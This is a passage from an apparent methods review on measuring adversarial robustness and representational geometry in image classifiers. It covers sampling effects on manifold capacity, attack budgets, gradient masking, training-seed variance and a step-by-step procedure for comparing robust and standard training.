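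A classifier can receive a robustness certificate for a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it useless even though it receives a certificate everywhere. Certified distances are informative about robustness only for images the classifier labels correctly.

### Points per class and random projection

The 2021 study used 50 points per class. Measured class-manifold capacity has a lower bound of 2/M, where M is the number of points per class, so the bound in that study was 0.04. The lowest capacities it reported, about 0.08, were only twice that. With more points per class, the lowest-scoring networks might have scored lower still, and the differences between networks might have been larger.

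Small samples also shrink the measured differences in dimension. If two classes have true participation ratios of 25 and 100 and each is sampled with 50 points, the finite-sample formula from Chun and colleagues gives measured values of about 17 and 33, so a fourfold difference looks like a twofold one. Measuring one network with 50 points per class and another with 500 could even reverse which one appears to have the higher dimension.

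Random projection is a smaller source of error. Projecting to 5,000 dimensions typically changes the squared distance between two given points by about 2%. But a projection treats all directions alike, so it doesn't preserve the few directions that the readout uses. Measuring the distance to the trained boundary therefore requires the original features.

### The norm and the budget

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. This is their accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and three random starts:

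| Training budget | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss during an attack followed nearly the same curve in both networks, ending at 0.388 in one and 0.440 in the other. Durgule concludes that such curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. However, the attacks used ε = 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, and the large difference in accuracy appears only at ε = 0.2. The experiment shows that geometry measured at one attack budget may be a poor guide to robustness at another, but it doesn't establish whether curves measured at ε = 0.2 would reflect the difference in accuracy there.

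The networks did differ in how closely successive gradients agreed. At the first step of the attack, their average cosine similarity was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. Li and colleagues treat low agreement between gradients as a sign of gradient masking, and Durgule didn't run AutoAttack, so the figure of 68.24% may be too high.

### Seeds of the analysis and seeds of the training

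The error bars for the ImageNet networks in Dapello and colleagues' figures come from repeating the analysis on the same trained networks. They show how precisely the method measures each network, but not how much retraining the network would change the result.

Results can vary much more between training runs than between repeated analyses of the same network. For example, two training methods might produce one network each, with capacities of 0.15 and 0.14, and repeating the analysis might change these values by only 0.002. If retraining typically changes capacity by 0.02, the gap of 0.01 between the two networks is not evidence that the methods differ in capacity. Large variation between training runs is a realistic possibility, since the two TRADES runs above differ by a factor of two in robust accuracy.

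For a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of independently trained networks. Using more images, projections or attack restarts doesn't increase it. Having few networks limits how small the p-value can be. In a two-sided permutation test with three networks per method, even a perfect separation of the two groups gives a p-value of 0.1. With five per method, it gives 0.008.

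### Large shifts that leave the decision unchanged

Last-layer activity can move a long way without changing the predicted class. When an attack shifts this activity by Δz, the score gap between classes i and j changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · Δz, so only movement along the difference between the two readout vectors affects that gap. In a network with 640 features and ten classes, all the score gaps together depend on at most nine directions, and movement of any size along the other 631 leaves them unchanged.

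For example, suppose an image has a feature-space margin of 0.5 in each of two networks. In the first, an attack moves the activity by 10 units but only 0.1 units towards the boundary. In the second, it moves the activity by 1 unit and 0.6 units towards the boundary. The shift is ten times larger in the first network, but only the second network misclassifies the image.

*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness through the Geometry of Neural Representations*, a talk from October 2025, compared last-layer activity for clean and perturbed data in networks trained with three types of attack at various strengths. It used Euclidean distance, the recovery of nearest neighbours, and maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of points differ as distributions. Some of the networks with the smallest drops in accuracy still had large shifts in activity. According to the abstract, internal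 geometry can reveal vulnerabilities that are not apparent from accuracy.

The observation is plausible, but the conclusion needs more evidence. None of these measures accounts for the readout, so large harmless shifts are to be expected. Euclidean distances also depend on the scale of each network's features. Showing a hidden vulnerability would require a stronger attack that defeats the networks with large shifts but not those with small ones. The abstract reports no such test and no figures for the shifts or the accuracies. In the 2026 study by Ismalej and colleagues, which has a very similar design, much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and geometry came from comparing attacks of unequal strength.

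### A procedure for comparing networks

A sound comparison of a robust training method with standard training could go as follows.

1. Before measuring anything, write down the norm, the range of budgets and the geometric difference that the hypothesis predicts.
2. Train at least five networks per method from different seeds, with the same architecture, data and training schedule. Add a control group trained on random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of attacks from that of any added variation.
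3. Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack at several budgets, including some small enough for the standard networks to survive. Follow the checklist that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises: adapt the attack to the defence, use attacks of different kinds, and confirm that they have converged. For noisy networks, increase the number of gradient samples until accuracy stops falling.
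4. For each correctly classified image, keep the shortest perturbation that any attack found. Where certification of the network itself is feasible, report the certified lower bound next to it.
5. Record activity for the same images in every network under four conditions: clean, attacked through the network's own gradients, attacked through another network's gradients, and randomly perturbed. The last two can use identical inputs for all networks.
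6. Use the same number of points per class and the same number of features throughout, and repeat the analysis with half as many points. Calculate each measure on raw and on standardised features. If a measure involves a confidence threshold, set it separately for each network.
7. Split every shift in activity into the part along the readout direction and the rest, and report both relative to the feature-space margin. Report the input-space distance as well.
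8. Average over images and analysis seeds to get one value per network, and do the statistics on those values. Then check the predicted difference in an architecture that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
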